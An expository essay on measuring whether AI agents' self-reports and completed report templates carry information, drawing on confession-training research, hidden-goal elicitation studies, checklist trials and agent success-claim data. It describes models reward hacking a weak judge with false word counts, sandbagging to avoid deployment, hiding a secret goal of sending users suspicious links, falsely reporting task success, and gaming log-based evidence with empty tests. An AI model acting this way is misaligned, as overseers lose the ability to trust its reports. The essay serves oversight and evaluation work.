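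In one experiment, a computer drew a ball from an urn with one red ball and two blue ones. The receiver earned $2 for guessing the colour correctly, and the sender earned $2 whenever the receiver guessed red. The sender could send "red", "blue" or an empty message. In the verifiable version, the software blocked false colours, so the sender could hide the colour but not misstate it. In the unverifiable version, the sender could send any of the three messages, whatever the ball's colour.

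Before seeing the ball, the sender publicly chose a plan for what to send in each case. After seeing it, the sender could secretly change the plan. The original plan had a 20%, 80% or 100% chance of staying in force, depending on the group. The researchers ran all six combinations with 384 New York University students, who played 25 rounds each.

They measured the information sent as the correlation between the ball's colour and the guess that an ideal receiver would make. A value of 1 means that this receiver would always guess correctly, and 0 means that the messages would not help at all:

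| | Plan binds 20% of the time | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiable, predicted | 1 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Verifiable, observed | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Unverifiable, predicted | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Unverifiable, observed | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.34 |

In the unverifiable version, when senders' plans rarely bound them, their messages carried too little information to be of much use. A careful reader would have put the chance of red at 41% on average when the ball was red and at 30% when it was blue, a difference too small to change the guess.

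Binding plans helped, as the theory predicts. A sender who can't deviate from the plan does best by sending "red" for every red ball and for half of the blue ones. "Red" is then true half the time, just often enough for the receiver to guess red. But the ban on false messages still made a large difference when plans bound completely, although the theory predicts it should make none. Using receivers' actual guesses, the correlation was 0.68 with the ban and 0.22 without it. The researchers attribute much of the gap to senders who behaved as if their plans did not bind them, and so never used their power to commit.

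For the confidence line, this suggests that a promised rule has some value if the agent can't depart from it, for instance because a program calculates the answer from the test results. Evidence the agent can't falsify is more valuable. The experiment's senders always wanted the same guess, so it can't test Lizzeri and colleagues' warning that verification may do harm.

People often tell more of the truth than cheap-talk theory predicts. Fréchette and colleagues cite an experiment by Cai and Wang (2006) in which senders revealed more than they should have in theory and receivers trusted them too much. But in the experiment in *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking* (Lafky, Lai and Lim, 2022), the vast majority of truthful messages about private information were also the sender's best move, given what the sender believed about the other player. Such honesty could disappear when the incentives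 change, so it may not be enough to make an unchecked field work.

### Giving the reporter a reason to be candid

The developer may be able to change the incentives herself. Suppose she loses 1 if she tests a change by hand and 10 if a fault reaches customers, so she wants to test whenever the chance of a fault exceeds 10%. The agent gains 1 if she accepts the change without testing and loses D if a fault reaches customers. The form includes the question "Does this need testing by hand?" The chance of a fault is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%.

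| Agent's loss from a fault (D) | It answers "no" when the chance of a fault is | Average chance behind a "no" | What the developer does with a "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything | 50% | Tests anyway |
| 4 | Below 25% | 12.5% | Tests anyway |
| 8 | Below 12.5% | 6.25% | Accepts |

The agent doesn't have to share all of her loss for the field to be useful. Here, D only has to exceed 5, which is half of what she loses. But an AI agent has a D only if training or instructions gave it one, and nobody can easily tell whether they did.

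A different approach is to leave the motive for the main work alone and reward the report separately. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early test of this. After a language model has given its answer, a further instruction requires it to write a "confession", which is in effect a template with three fields:

- every explicit and implicit instruction, constraint and objective that the answer should have met;
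- whether the answer met each one;
- any uncertainties, ambiguities or difficult judgement calls.

During training, another model scores the confession on how complete its list is, how accurate its analysis is and how well it covers the uncertainties. That score never changes the reward for the main answer, so a model that cheats in its answer and admits it keeps any reward the cheating earned and also gets the reward for honesty.

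In the audit formula, this removes any main-task contribution to G, the gain from a false answer that the reviewer accepts, and leaves only the reward for the confession itself. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain why they expect honesty to earn more of that reward. Suppose a programming task is so hard that an honest attempt passes the tests 10% of the time, while a cheating one passes 50% of the time. Training will then favour cheating. The judge might also accept a false denial in the confession 50% of the time. But a model that cheated can point to the line where it did so, and the judge can easily confirm a specific fault. Admitting the cheating earns more reward on average as long as the judge accepts true admissions more often than false denials.

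OpenAI tested this by training a model against a deliberately weak judge. One task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, so the model learned to print "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths. As the model did this more often, the judge's accuracy on the main answers fell. The same judge also scored the confessions, yet by the end the model admitted nearly 100% of the cases in which it had failed to comply. This is the best evidence for the method, because the two rewards were equally easy to fool, but the confessions became more honest while the answers became more deceptive. The evidence comes from only one kind of task, in which a reader can confirm the fault by counting words.

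### What the 4.4 percent figure counts

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking, its main reasoning model in 2025, to write confessions and then tried it on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour. It sorted the results into four outcomes:

| | Model confessed | Model did not confess |
|---|---|---|
| Answer did not comply | True positive | False negative |
| Answer complied | False positive | True negative |

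Averaged across the tests, the probability of a false negative was 4.4%. OpenAI defines this as the chance that the model fails to comply and then doesn't confess. The share of failures that the model doesn't confess could be much higher. If the model failed to comply in 50 of 100 answers, a rate of 4.4% would mean that it didn't confess about 9% of its failures. If it failed in only 10, it didn't confess 44% of them.

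A reviewer reading a clean confession needs the second kind of figure. If the model never confesses to a fault it didn't commit, the likelihood ratio of a clean confession would be about 11 in the first case and just over 2 in the second. Neither number would apply to ordinary use, where tasks aren't chosen to provoke misconduct.

OpenAI reports that nearly all the missed cases involved genuine confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model hadn't noticed its mistake. Rewarding honesty can't make a reporter disclose a fault it doesn't know about. Like "known problems: none" on the handover form, a clean confession doesn't rule out problems the reporter is unaware of.

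Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a somewhat improved version of the training. Training changed little when the model had behaved well, but when it had behaved badly, the trained model was much more likely to name an objective it had failed as a result, and less likely to write that it was unsure. Results got worse on one test for sandbagging (deliberately doing badly), in which the model had learned that a score above 50% would stop its developers from deploying it. In most of the confessions that missed the sandbagging, the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't explain that it was trying to stay below the limit.

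They also concede that the rigid format can miss problems nobody thought to ask about. A model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, has no fixed format and may reveal those problems. In many of their early comparisons, a monitor that read confessions did worse than one that read the chain of thought, although confessions improved monitoring in some cases.

### Objections to trained confessions

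Some critics question whether the training made the model more honest. If the model already answered such questions truthfully, its scores may have risen because it learned to search its own work more thoroughly. The shift from "unsure" to a definite admission fits that explanation at least as well as it fits a change in honesty. Thoroughness would still be useful to a reviewer, but it gives less reason than honesty would to trust the report when the model has something to hide. Distinguishing the two explanations would require starting with a model that lies in its report.

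Li, Phuong and Tan (2026), in *Spilling the Beans*, did begin there, using a different method. They gave GPT-4.1, an earlier OpenAI model, a hidden goal alongside its ordinary task and told it to keep the goal secret. In one case, the goal was to send the user a suspicious link while tutoring them. When asked afterwards whether it had hidden goals, the untrained model always denied it.

They then trained the model on 770 short exchanges about school-level facts. In each exchange, the model gave an answer, was asked whether it was true, and replied honestly. Half of the first answers were wrong. This honesty carried over to the secret goals, although the training examples contained none. The researchers measured detection with an F1 score, which combines the share of admissions that are correct with the share of hidden goals that the model admits. The score rose from 0 to 0.98, and the model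 falsely confessed in at most 1% of the cases without a hidden goal. Further questions revealed 28% to 100% of the details, depending on the task.

This shows that training can turn false denials into admissions, at least for one model and four tasks. But the goals came from written instructions that the model could still read when questioned. A tendency learned in training, which the model can't read anywhere, might be harder to uncover this way. The score also measures whether the model had been given a hidden goal, not whether it acted on it. Questions about whether the model was causing harm worked less well than direct questions about hidden goals.

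A second objection concerns faults that the judge would almost never find. A commenter on the post by Barak and colleagues imagined a model that had subtly tampered with the measurements used to grade it. The judge has a 0.1% chance of noticing the tampering. If the model explains it, there is a 5% chance that the judge misunderstands and marks the confession as inaccurate. A false denial then succeeds 99.9% of the time and a true admission 95%, so training would favour hiding the tampering and confessing to some small fault instead. To reverse this, the penalty for a caught denial would have to be at least 50 times the loss from a misunderstood admission.

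Barak replied that his team was adding a heavy penalty for failing to report any tampering or judgement call, and was considering giving the judge more computing time than the model it judges. Both would help, but the penalty has no effect on tampering that the judge can't detect.

Judges can also mistake honest reporters for liars. *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (2026) tested language models on deciding from a verified record whether a reporter was truthful. The models caught the liars but also condemned some honest reporters, at a rate that varied with irrelevant details such as how the question was worded. The study covered only three models and 64 simulated cases, and the models had to answer without writing out their reasoning. If judges in training behave similarly, they will weaken the reward for honesty that the method depends on.

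Another commenter raised the deeper problem that a model could learn to write what a human reader would conclude from the visible evidence, whether or not it knows better. During training, such answers earn the same reward as the truth when the reader's conclusion is right, and a higher one when it is wrong. Barak replies that a model can't perfectly predict what the judge will believe, so it is safer to admit the truth. That is plausible while judges are about as capable as the models they judge, but less so as models get better at predicting what judges will believe.

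### Where the checking takes place

Confessions still have to be checked against a record. OpenAI's judge doesn't need a label saying in advance whether an answer complied, but it does compare each confession with the answer it describes. This checking happens during training and can cover a great many reports before the developer sees the first one. She doesn't have to audit each confession herself, but she has to trust checks she never saw, as she would with a testing service.

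This approach has limits. The judge can confirm "I printed a false word count" from a single line of text, but "I met every objective" is as hard to check as the work itself. "I ran the test" and "I found nothing else" differ in the same way. The developer also relies on the model keeping the habit outside training. A model that can tell when nobody is scoring it might behave differently, and the supplier might replace it with a new version.

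A trainer might be able to check some fields that the reader of a report can't. For example, the trainer could give the model thousands of programming tasks with hidden tests, ask how confident it is each time, and reward it when its confidence matches the results. One participant in the discussion suggested something similar for confessions, using tasks with subtle ways to cheat that the judge knows about beforehand. Critics replied that a capable model might recognise the planted cases and be candid only there.

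*Split Personality Training* (2026) addresses a narrower problem, which is that training a model for honesty could in principle make it worse at its task. OpenAI's method carries this risk because it trains the same weights that do the main work. The paper instead trains honest reporting into an adapter, a small set of extra weights that stays switched off until the work is finished. Training the adapter can't affect the main work, but somebody still has to judge whether the reports are true.

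A developer who buys an agent trained in one of these ways can undo some of the benefit. If she logs which reports led her to reject work, and the supplier trains later models on those logs, that training will penalize admissions. She can still reject faulty code, but she should ask the supplier to keep the reward for the report separate from the acceptance decision, and test for herself whether the answers are accurate.

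### What an uninformative answer costs

A useless field is harmless only if the reader ignores it, and real readers may not. Suppose 60% of agents' changes are right, and a developer gains 1 by accepting a right change and loses 2.5 by accepting a wrong one. She should accept only if she is at least 71% sure, so without the confidence line she tests every change by hand. Every agent writes "high", so the answer carries no information. But if she treats it as twice as likely to come from good work as from bad, her confidence rises to 75% and she accepts. She expects to gain about 0.13 per change but loses 0.4 on average.

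A completed line can also stop her from asking a question that a blank would have prompted. Paris, Moon and Guo (2026), in *Don't Trust the Process*, warn that verification processes for AI can lead to misplaced trust. Their subject is AI governance, and it is only an inference that a form with six completed lines has a similar effect, but it seems reasonable given how readily receivers in the cheap-talk experiments believed what they read.

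Telling readers to distrust the field can lead them to reject true answers. *Verification Required* (2026), a study of AI systems that exchange messages with both checkable and uncheckable content, has a separate measure for wrongly suspecting truthful claims. A developer who learns to dismiss everything an agent writes about its own work will also dismiss the warning about the sample invoice.

She should drop the confidence line if all agents give the same answer, or if the answer wouldn't change her decision. If she has reason to believe an agent's stated confidence, three levels are probably enough. She can print the answer below the checked fields, under the heading "The agent's own view, which nobody has checked", and leave it out of any count of completed fields.

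## Testing whether a completed template informs its reader

To know whether agents write "high" or "checked" regardless of the facts, the developer needs to see what they write when the true answer is "low" or "not checked". In everyday use she seldom learns which answers were false, so she can learn more from a set of cases where she already knows the truth.

### Running the test

Take the field that asks whether the agent checked month-end dates. The developer needs, say, 100 cases in which an agent finished the check and 100 in which it didn't. The testing service's log lets her sort past jobs into these two groups. If there are too few unfinished cases, she can create more by cutting agents' time short. The test then has four steps:

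1. Write down what counts as a finished check before reading any report.
2. Have someone who hasn't seen the reports sort the cases by that rule.
3. Collect a completed template for every case, written under the usual conditions.
4. Divide the share of finished cases marked "checked" by the share of unfinished ones marked "checked".

The result is the likelihood ratio. In this invented example, she tests one template that accepts any typed answer and another that requires an entry in the log:

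| Template | "Checked" in 100 finished cases | "Checked" in 100 unfinished cases | Likelihood ratio | Chance that "checked" is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed answer | 98 | 70 | 1.4 | 68% |
| Answer tied to the log | 98 | 8 | 12.25 | 95% |

The last column assumes that 60% of agents do the check, so the odds before reading the answer are 60 to 40, or 1.5. Multiplying 1.5 by 1.4 gives odds of 2.1, or a probability of 68%. Multiplying 1.5 by 12.25 gives odds of about 18, or a probability of 95%. The eight remaining false answers might come from runs that started, left an entry in the log and then crashed.

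The sizes of the two groups don't have to match the proportions in everyday work, because the likelihood ratio doesn't depend on how many cases are in each, but the 60% must come from everyday work. The unfinished cases should resemble ordinary ones, because an agent that couldn't reach a database has a good excuse and may admit the gap more readily than one that skipped the test.

The developer should also work out the ratio for "not checked". With typed answers, two finished cases and 30 unfinished ones have this answer, so there is only a 9% chance that the agent did the check. She can therefore believe "not checked" even though "checked" means very little on the same form.

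Two hundred cases are enough to tell these templates apart, but not to measure the second one precisely. A standard approximation puts the uncertainty in the logarithm of the ratio at

√(1/98 − 1/100 + 1/8 − 1/100) = 0.34,

which gives a 95% interval from 6.3 to 24. The chance that "checked" is true then lies between 90% and 97%, if the 60% is right. For typed answers the interval runs from 1.2 to 1.6, and the chance from 65% to 71%. If the developer has to be 90% sure before she accepts the work, she needs a ratio of at least 6, which the second template only just meets at the bottom of its interval.

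A small test can make false answers seem rarer than they are. If none of 20 unfinished cases is falsely marked "checked", the true rate of false answers could still be as high as 14%. The intervals also assume that the cases are independent, but 100 reports by one agent on nearly identical tasks give her less information than 100 varied ones.

### What a completion rate leaves out

Organisations often track how many of their forms are complete. In the example, both templates have a 100% completion rate, so that measure doesn't show the improvement. The share of "checked" answers falls from 84% to 53% of the 200 test cases, so a manager who wanted to raise it would go back to the worse template.

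NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, requires a checklist about matters such as reproducibility and ethics, in which authors answer "yes", "no" or "NA" and add a sentence or two of justification. Under the rules reprinted in *FormCoach* (2025), the conference rejects papers without the checklist before review, so a high completion rate is no sign of careful work. Conferences on language processing used a similar form. According to *Reproducibility in NLP* (2023), authors had to state whether their papers included details such as the number of parameters in a model, but didn't have to include them.

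Authors may also have a reason to prefer one answer. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020) reports that at NeurIPS 2019, for many of the questions, papers that answered "yes" were accepted at a higher rate. This may be because better papers could answer "yes" more often, but an author who knows about the pattern will hesitate to answer "no".

*Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) argues that the NeurIPS checklist verifies what authors intended to do, not what they did. Someone who invented results could fill in a longer checklist just as easily. In 2024 NeurIPS tried an AI assistant that compared authors' answers with their papers. The assistant could detect missing error bars but not made-up ones. To test the checklist properly, a conference would need to take papers whose experiments had been rerun and compare the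 answers from papers whose results were reproduced with the answers from papers whose results weren't.

Hospitals have had a similar problem with the surgical safety checklist, which the World Health Organization introduced in 2008. Teams are supposed to go through it aloud before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. *Implementing a surgical checklist* (Levy, Senter and Hawkins, 2012) studied its use at a children's hospital that reported excellent compliance. But the team had completed more than half of the items in only 4 of 142 audits, according to a review, *Effectiveness and meaningful use of paediatric surgical safety checklists* (Lagoo, Lopushinsky and colleagues, 2017). Several staff interviewed for *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists* mentioned one reason for such gaps: people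 marked the review as complete when it wasn't.

### Comparing forms with what happened

The totals in Levy's study can't show whether a tick was more likely when the team had done the item. Testing that requires matching each form with its own operation. Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, did this for 45 gynaecological operations in Copenhagen, using video and sound from the operating room. A nurse ticked the 28 items in the patient's electronic record. On average the records showed 89% of the items as done, but the researchers heard only 47% at the right time.

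They published the totals for each item and how often the two sources agreed, which is enough to work out the likelihood ratios:

| Item | Ticked when the team said it | Ticked when the team didn't | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known allergies | 34 of 37 | 6 of 8 | 1.23 |
| Patient's consent | 31 of 32 | 11 of 13 | 1.14 |
| Risk of aspiration (breathing in stomach contents) | 21 of 30 | 10 of 15 | 1.05 |
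| Procedure verified before anaesthesia | 27 of 27 | 18 of 18 | 1.00 |

The third row shows that similar totals can hide inaccurate reporting. Teams discussed the risk of aspiration in 30 operations and the nurses ticked it in 31, but these were often different operations, so a reader could learn almost nothing from the tick about the patient in question.

These ratios are rough because the numbers are small, and they all come from one operating room. The researchers also applied a strict standard, crediting an item only if somebody said it aloud in the right phase. Teams counted the sponges and instruments in every operation, for example, but often too early to qualify. They also checked the pulse oximeter, which measures blood oxygen, without announcing it. A nurse who ticked these items may have meant that the work was done, and would have been right. The first step of the test matters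 because reporters and testers may understand "checked" differently.

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, compared reports by AI agents with the outcomes of their tasks. One source was AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps such as email, payments and shopping. An agent that finishes writes "success" or "fail" in a status field, and a program separately checks whether the apps ended up in the right state. Two of the four agent designs wrote "success" all 2,602 times that they wrote anything, so their field had a ratio of exactly 1. The other two sometimes wrote "fail", and Advani's counts imply these results for them:

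| Status | Task done | Task not done |
|---|---|---|
| "Success" | 589 | 1,425 |
| "Fail" | 0 | 454 |

Agents completed the task in only 24% of these runs. Among runs that reported "success", the share was 29%, which gives "success" a likelihood ratio of about 1.3. Every "fail" report was correct. The counts exclude 1,042 runs in which the agent never wrote a status. The agents used models from around 2024, so current ones may do better.

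Advani's other source, tau2-bench, has simulated customer-service conversations with newer models from eight families. Here Advani looked at how agents closed the conversations in 1,730 failed runs. They clearly claimed success in 45% of the failures on airline tasks and 47% on retail tasks, but in only 3% on telecom tasks. Even if every successful run ended with such a claim, the ratio could not exceed about 2.2 for airlines, whereas for telecom it could be as high as 29. (A prevalence figure alone, such as Yang and colleagues' finding that 37% of work reports contained an unfaithful claim, doesn't give a ratio.)

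In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer could see independently whether the fix had worked, which may be why agents made fewer false claims there. Advani treats this only as a hypothesis because it rests on one domain with 15 false claims. The share of failures that ended in a false claim ranged from 13% for one model to 79% for another, so a developer who switches agents should test her template again.

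### More checking, truer reports and better decisions

A new template might lead agents to do more checks, make their reports more accurate, or help the developer make better decisions. She should measure these separately, because any of them can improve without the others.

The best test of whether a required form changes the work behind it comes from animal research. The ARRIVE guidelines list what a paper on animal experiments should report, such as how the researchers chose the number of animals. *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* (Hair, Macleod and colleagues, 2019) randomly divided 1,689 manuscripts submitted to the journal *PLOS ONE* into two halves. For one half, the journal told authors that their manuscript couldn't advance until they had filled in an ARRIVE checklist, giving the page where they addressed each item. The other half went through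 the usual process.

The journal accepted 672 of the papers. Trained assessors, who didn't know which group a paper belonged to, scored each one twice against the guidelines' 38 items:

| | Usual process | Checklist requested |
|---|---|---|
| Papers assessed | 340 | 332 |
| Papers that met every item | 0 | 0 |
| Items met by the median paper | 36.8% | 39.5% |
| Papers that described the animals' living conditions | 52.1% | 74.1% |
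| Median time in the editorial office | 6 days | 9 days |

Only one of the 38 items, living conditions, improved by more than chance could explain, even though 301 of the 332 papers in the checklist group had a completed checklist. The journal let the other 31 papers through although their authors never sent one. The page numbers would have made the answers easy to check, but nobody compared the checklists with the manuscripts.

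The trial therefore can't show how accurate the answers were. Authors may have honestly marked most items as missing. *Reporting of 3Rs Approaches in Preclinical Animal Experimental Studies* found answers that didn't match the published text, which is some evidence against this, but only three of the papers it examined included a checklist. Hair and her colleagues also cite ten *Nature* journals that required a different checklist at the first revision, where reporting improved compared with other journals. They suggest that editors may have to check the answers, and that shorter lists would help.

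Their trial also shows that the right answer to a field can be hard to establish. The assessors nearly always agreed on whether a title named the species, but they agreed slightly less often than chance would predict on whether a paper specified the unit of analysis for at least one statistical test. A test can't measure how well reporters fill in a field if two trained readers can't agree on the right answer.

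When staff complete more of the checks, a ticked box can become more likely to be true even if the form stays uninformative. *Multifaceted interventions improve adherence to the surgical checklist* (Rogers, Kao and colleagues, 2014) describes a children's hospital that found its teams were skipping most of the items. The hospital held safety workshops, redesigned the checklist with the staff and introduced report cards. Observers watched 873 operations over three years, and the share of items completed rose from 30% to 96%. If nurses had ticked every box throughout, the likelihood ratio would have stayed at 1, but the share of ticks that were true would have risen from 30% to 96%. The study had no comparison group, so other changes at the hospital may have contributed.

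Whether a more accurate report improves decisions depends on what the reviewer does with it. Suppose, as before, that the developer loses 1 unit by looking up a "checked" answer and 10 by accepting a false one. Out of 100 everyday reports with typed answers, about 87 would read "checked" and 28 of those would be false. She should look up all 87 and lose 87 units. With answers tied to the log, 62 would read "checked" and about three of those would be false, so she can accept them all and expect to lose 32. But if she trusted the typed answers as much as the logged ones and accepted them all, she would lose 280.

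Advani also tested five language models, rather than people, as reviewers. The models read the runs and judged whether the agent had completed the task. Advani scored them by how often they rated a false success as more doubtful than a real one, where guessing would score 50%. The best score was 64%, and giving the models the full task specification didn't raise it. They rated confidently worded runs as more complete whatever the outcome.

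Four of the five models scored higher after Advani deleted the agent's closing message, and the best one rose from 58% to 64%. These gains could be due to chance, since some were tiny and the evaluation used only about 200 such runs. A developer can easily run the same comparison with her own reviewers by showing half of them the cases with the completed template and half the cases without it. If the second group decides as well as the first, the template isn't helping.

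She can compare formats in the same way. She would give agents the same tasks, randomly assign them a free-text note, a template or a template tied to the log, and record how many ran the month-end test, the likelihood ratio and how often her reviewers decided correctly. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) used a related design. Language models had to rate their own state every time they used a tool, and the experiment varied the language around the task instead of the report format. In one condition, instructions stated that words such as "strain" were cosmetic and that the ratings should reflect only the models' progress. As the paper's title indicates, the self-reports weren't stable when only the framing changed. A developer could similarly reword a field while keeping the facts the same. If the answers change, they partly reflect the wording.

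### Signs that a field has stopped working

A full test takes effort, so the developer needs simpler signs that one is due. One sign is that the answers are the same in every case, or that the answers to several items always change together. In the Copenhagen records, nurses ticked five of the items before anaesthesia in the same 31 operations and left all five empty in the other 14. These items covered matters as different as antibiotics, blood loss and the display of X-rays and scans. On the video, teams discussed one of the five items in 30 operations and each of the others in five or fewer. The ticks seem to have depended on how the nurse filled in that part of the form.

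Another sign is that nobody ever answers "not checked". This can be innocent, because a team that does 96% of its checks would rarely need to give that answer. The developer should compare the answers with a rough estimate from the log of how many checks were done. If 60% of agents run the month-end test and 87% claim to have run it, at least 27 in every 100 reports contain a false claim. Matching totals would be less conclusive because individual answers could still be wrong, as the aspiration item showed.

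Trust can also rise without any gain in accuracy, perhaps because the new form looks more thorough. To detect this, she can ask reviewers to estimate the probability that the agent did the check in each test case. Suppose a new layout raises their average estimate from 70% to 85% for finished and unfinished cases alike. The reviewers have become more confident but no better at telling the two apart. A satisfaction survey wouldn't reveal this. When NeurIPS asked its reviewers in 2019 whether the checklist answers were useful for evaluating a submission, 34% said yes, but false answers could have seemed useful to them too.

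### When reporters know about the test

Reporters who can recognise the test cases may answer honestly only in those cases. The *PLOS ONE* trial avoided this by keeping authors, editors and peer reviewers unaware of the experiment, and the researchers didn't name the journal in their published plan. In Gujarat, auditors under the old system didn't know that anyone would repeat their readings. The people in the Copenhagen operating room had agreed to the cameras, so they may have been more careful, although the system had been there for nearly a year.

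AI agents also need unannounced tests, using cases that look like ordinary jobs. The simplest way to get such cases is to select real jobs after the agents have submitted their reports, then check whether the reports were true. The developer should also keep using new cases, because if her old ones reach the supplier and become training data, the next version of the agent may do well on them without being more honest elsewhere.

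Agents can also learn what counts as evidence. Once "checked" requires an entry in the log, an agent can run an empty test with "month-end" in its name and truthfully report that the test ran. If the developer uses the same log to sort her test cases, she will count this as a finished check and the likelihood ratio will stay high. She therefore needs to judge at least some of the cases by a stricter standard than the field uses. For instance, she could plant a month-end fault in the code and see whether the agent's test fails.

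Automatic detectors have a similar weakness. Advani trained simple programs to recognise false claims from the words in the runs. One of them caught 72% of the false claims when it could flag a tenth of the runs for human review, compared with 13% for the best language model under the same limit. But its accuracy fell sharply when it moved between airline and retail tasks, because it relied on the vocabulary of each. Advani warns that agents trained to evade such a detector would require further defences. A supplier could cause the same problem by accident if it trained its agents on the detector's flags and they learned to word the same false claims differently.
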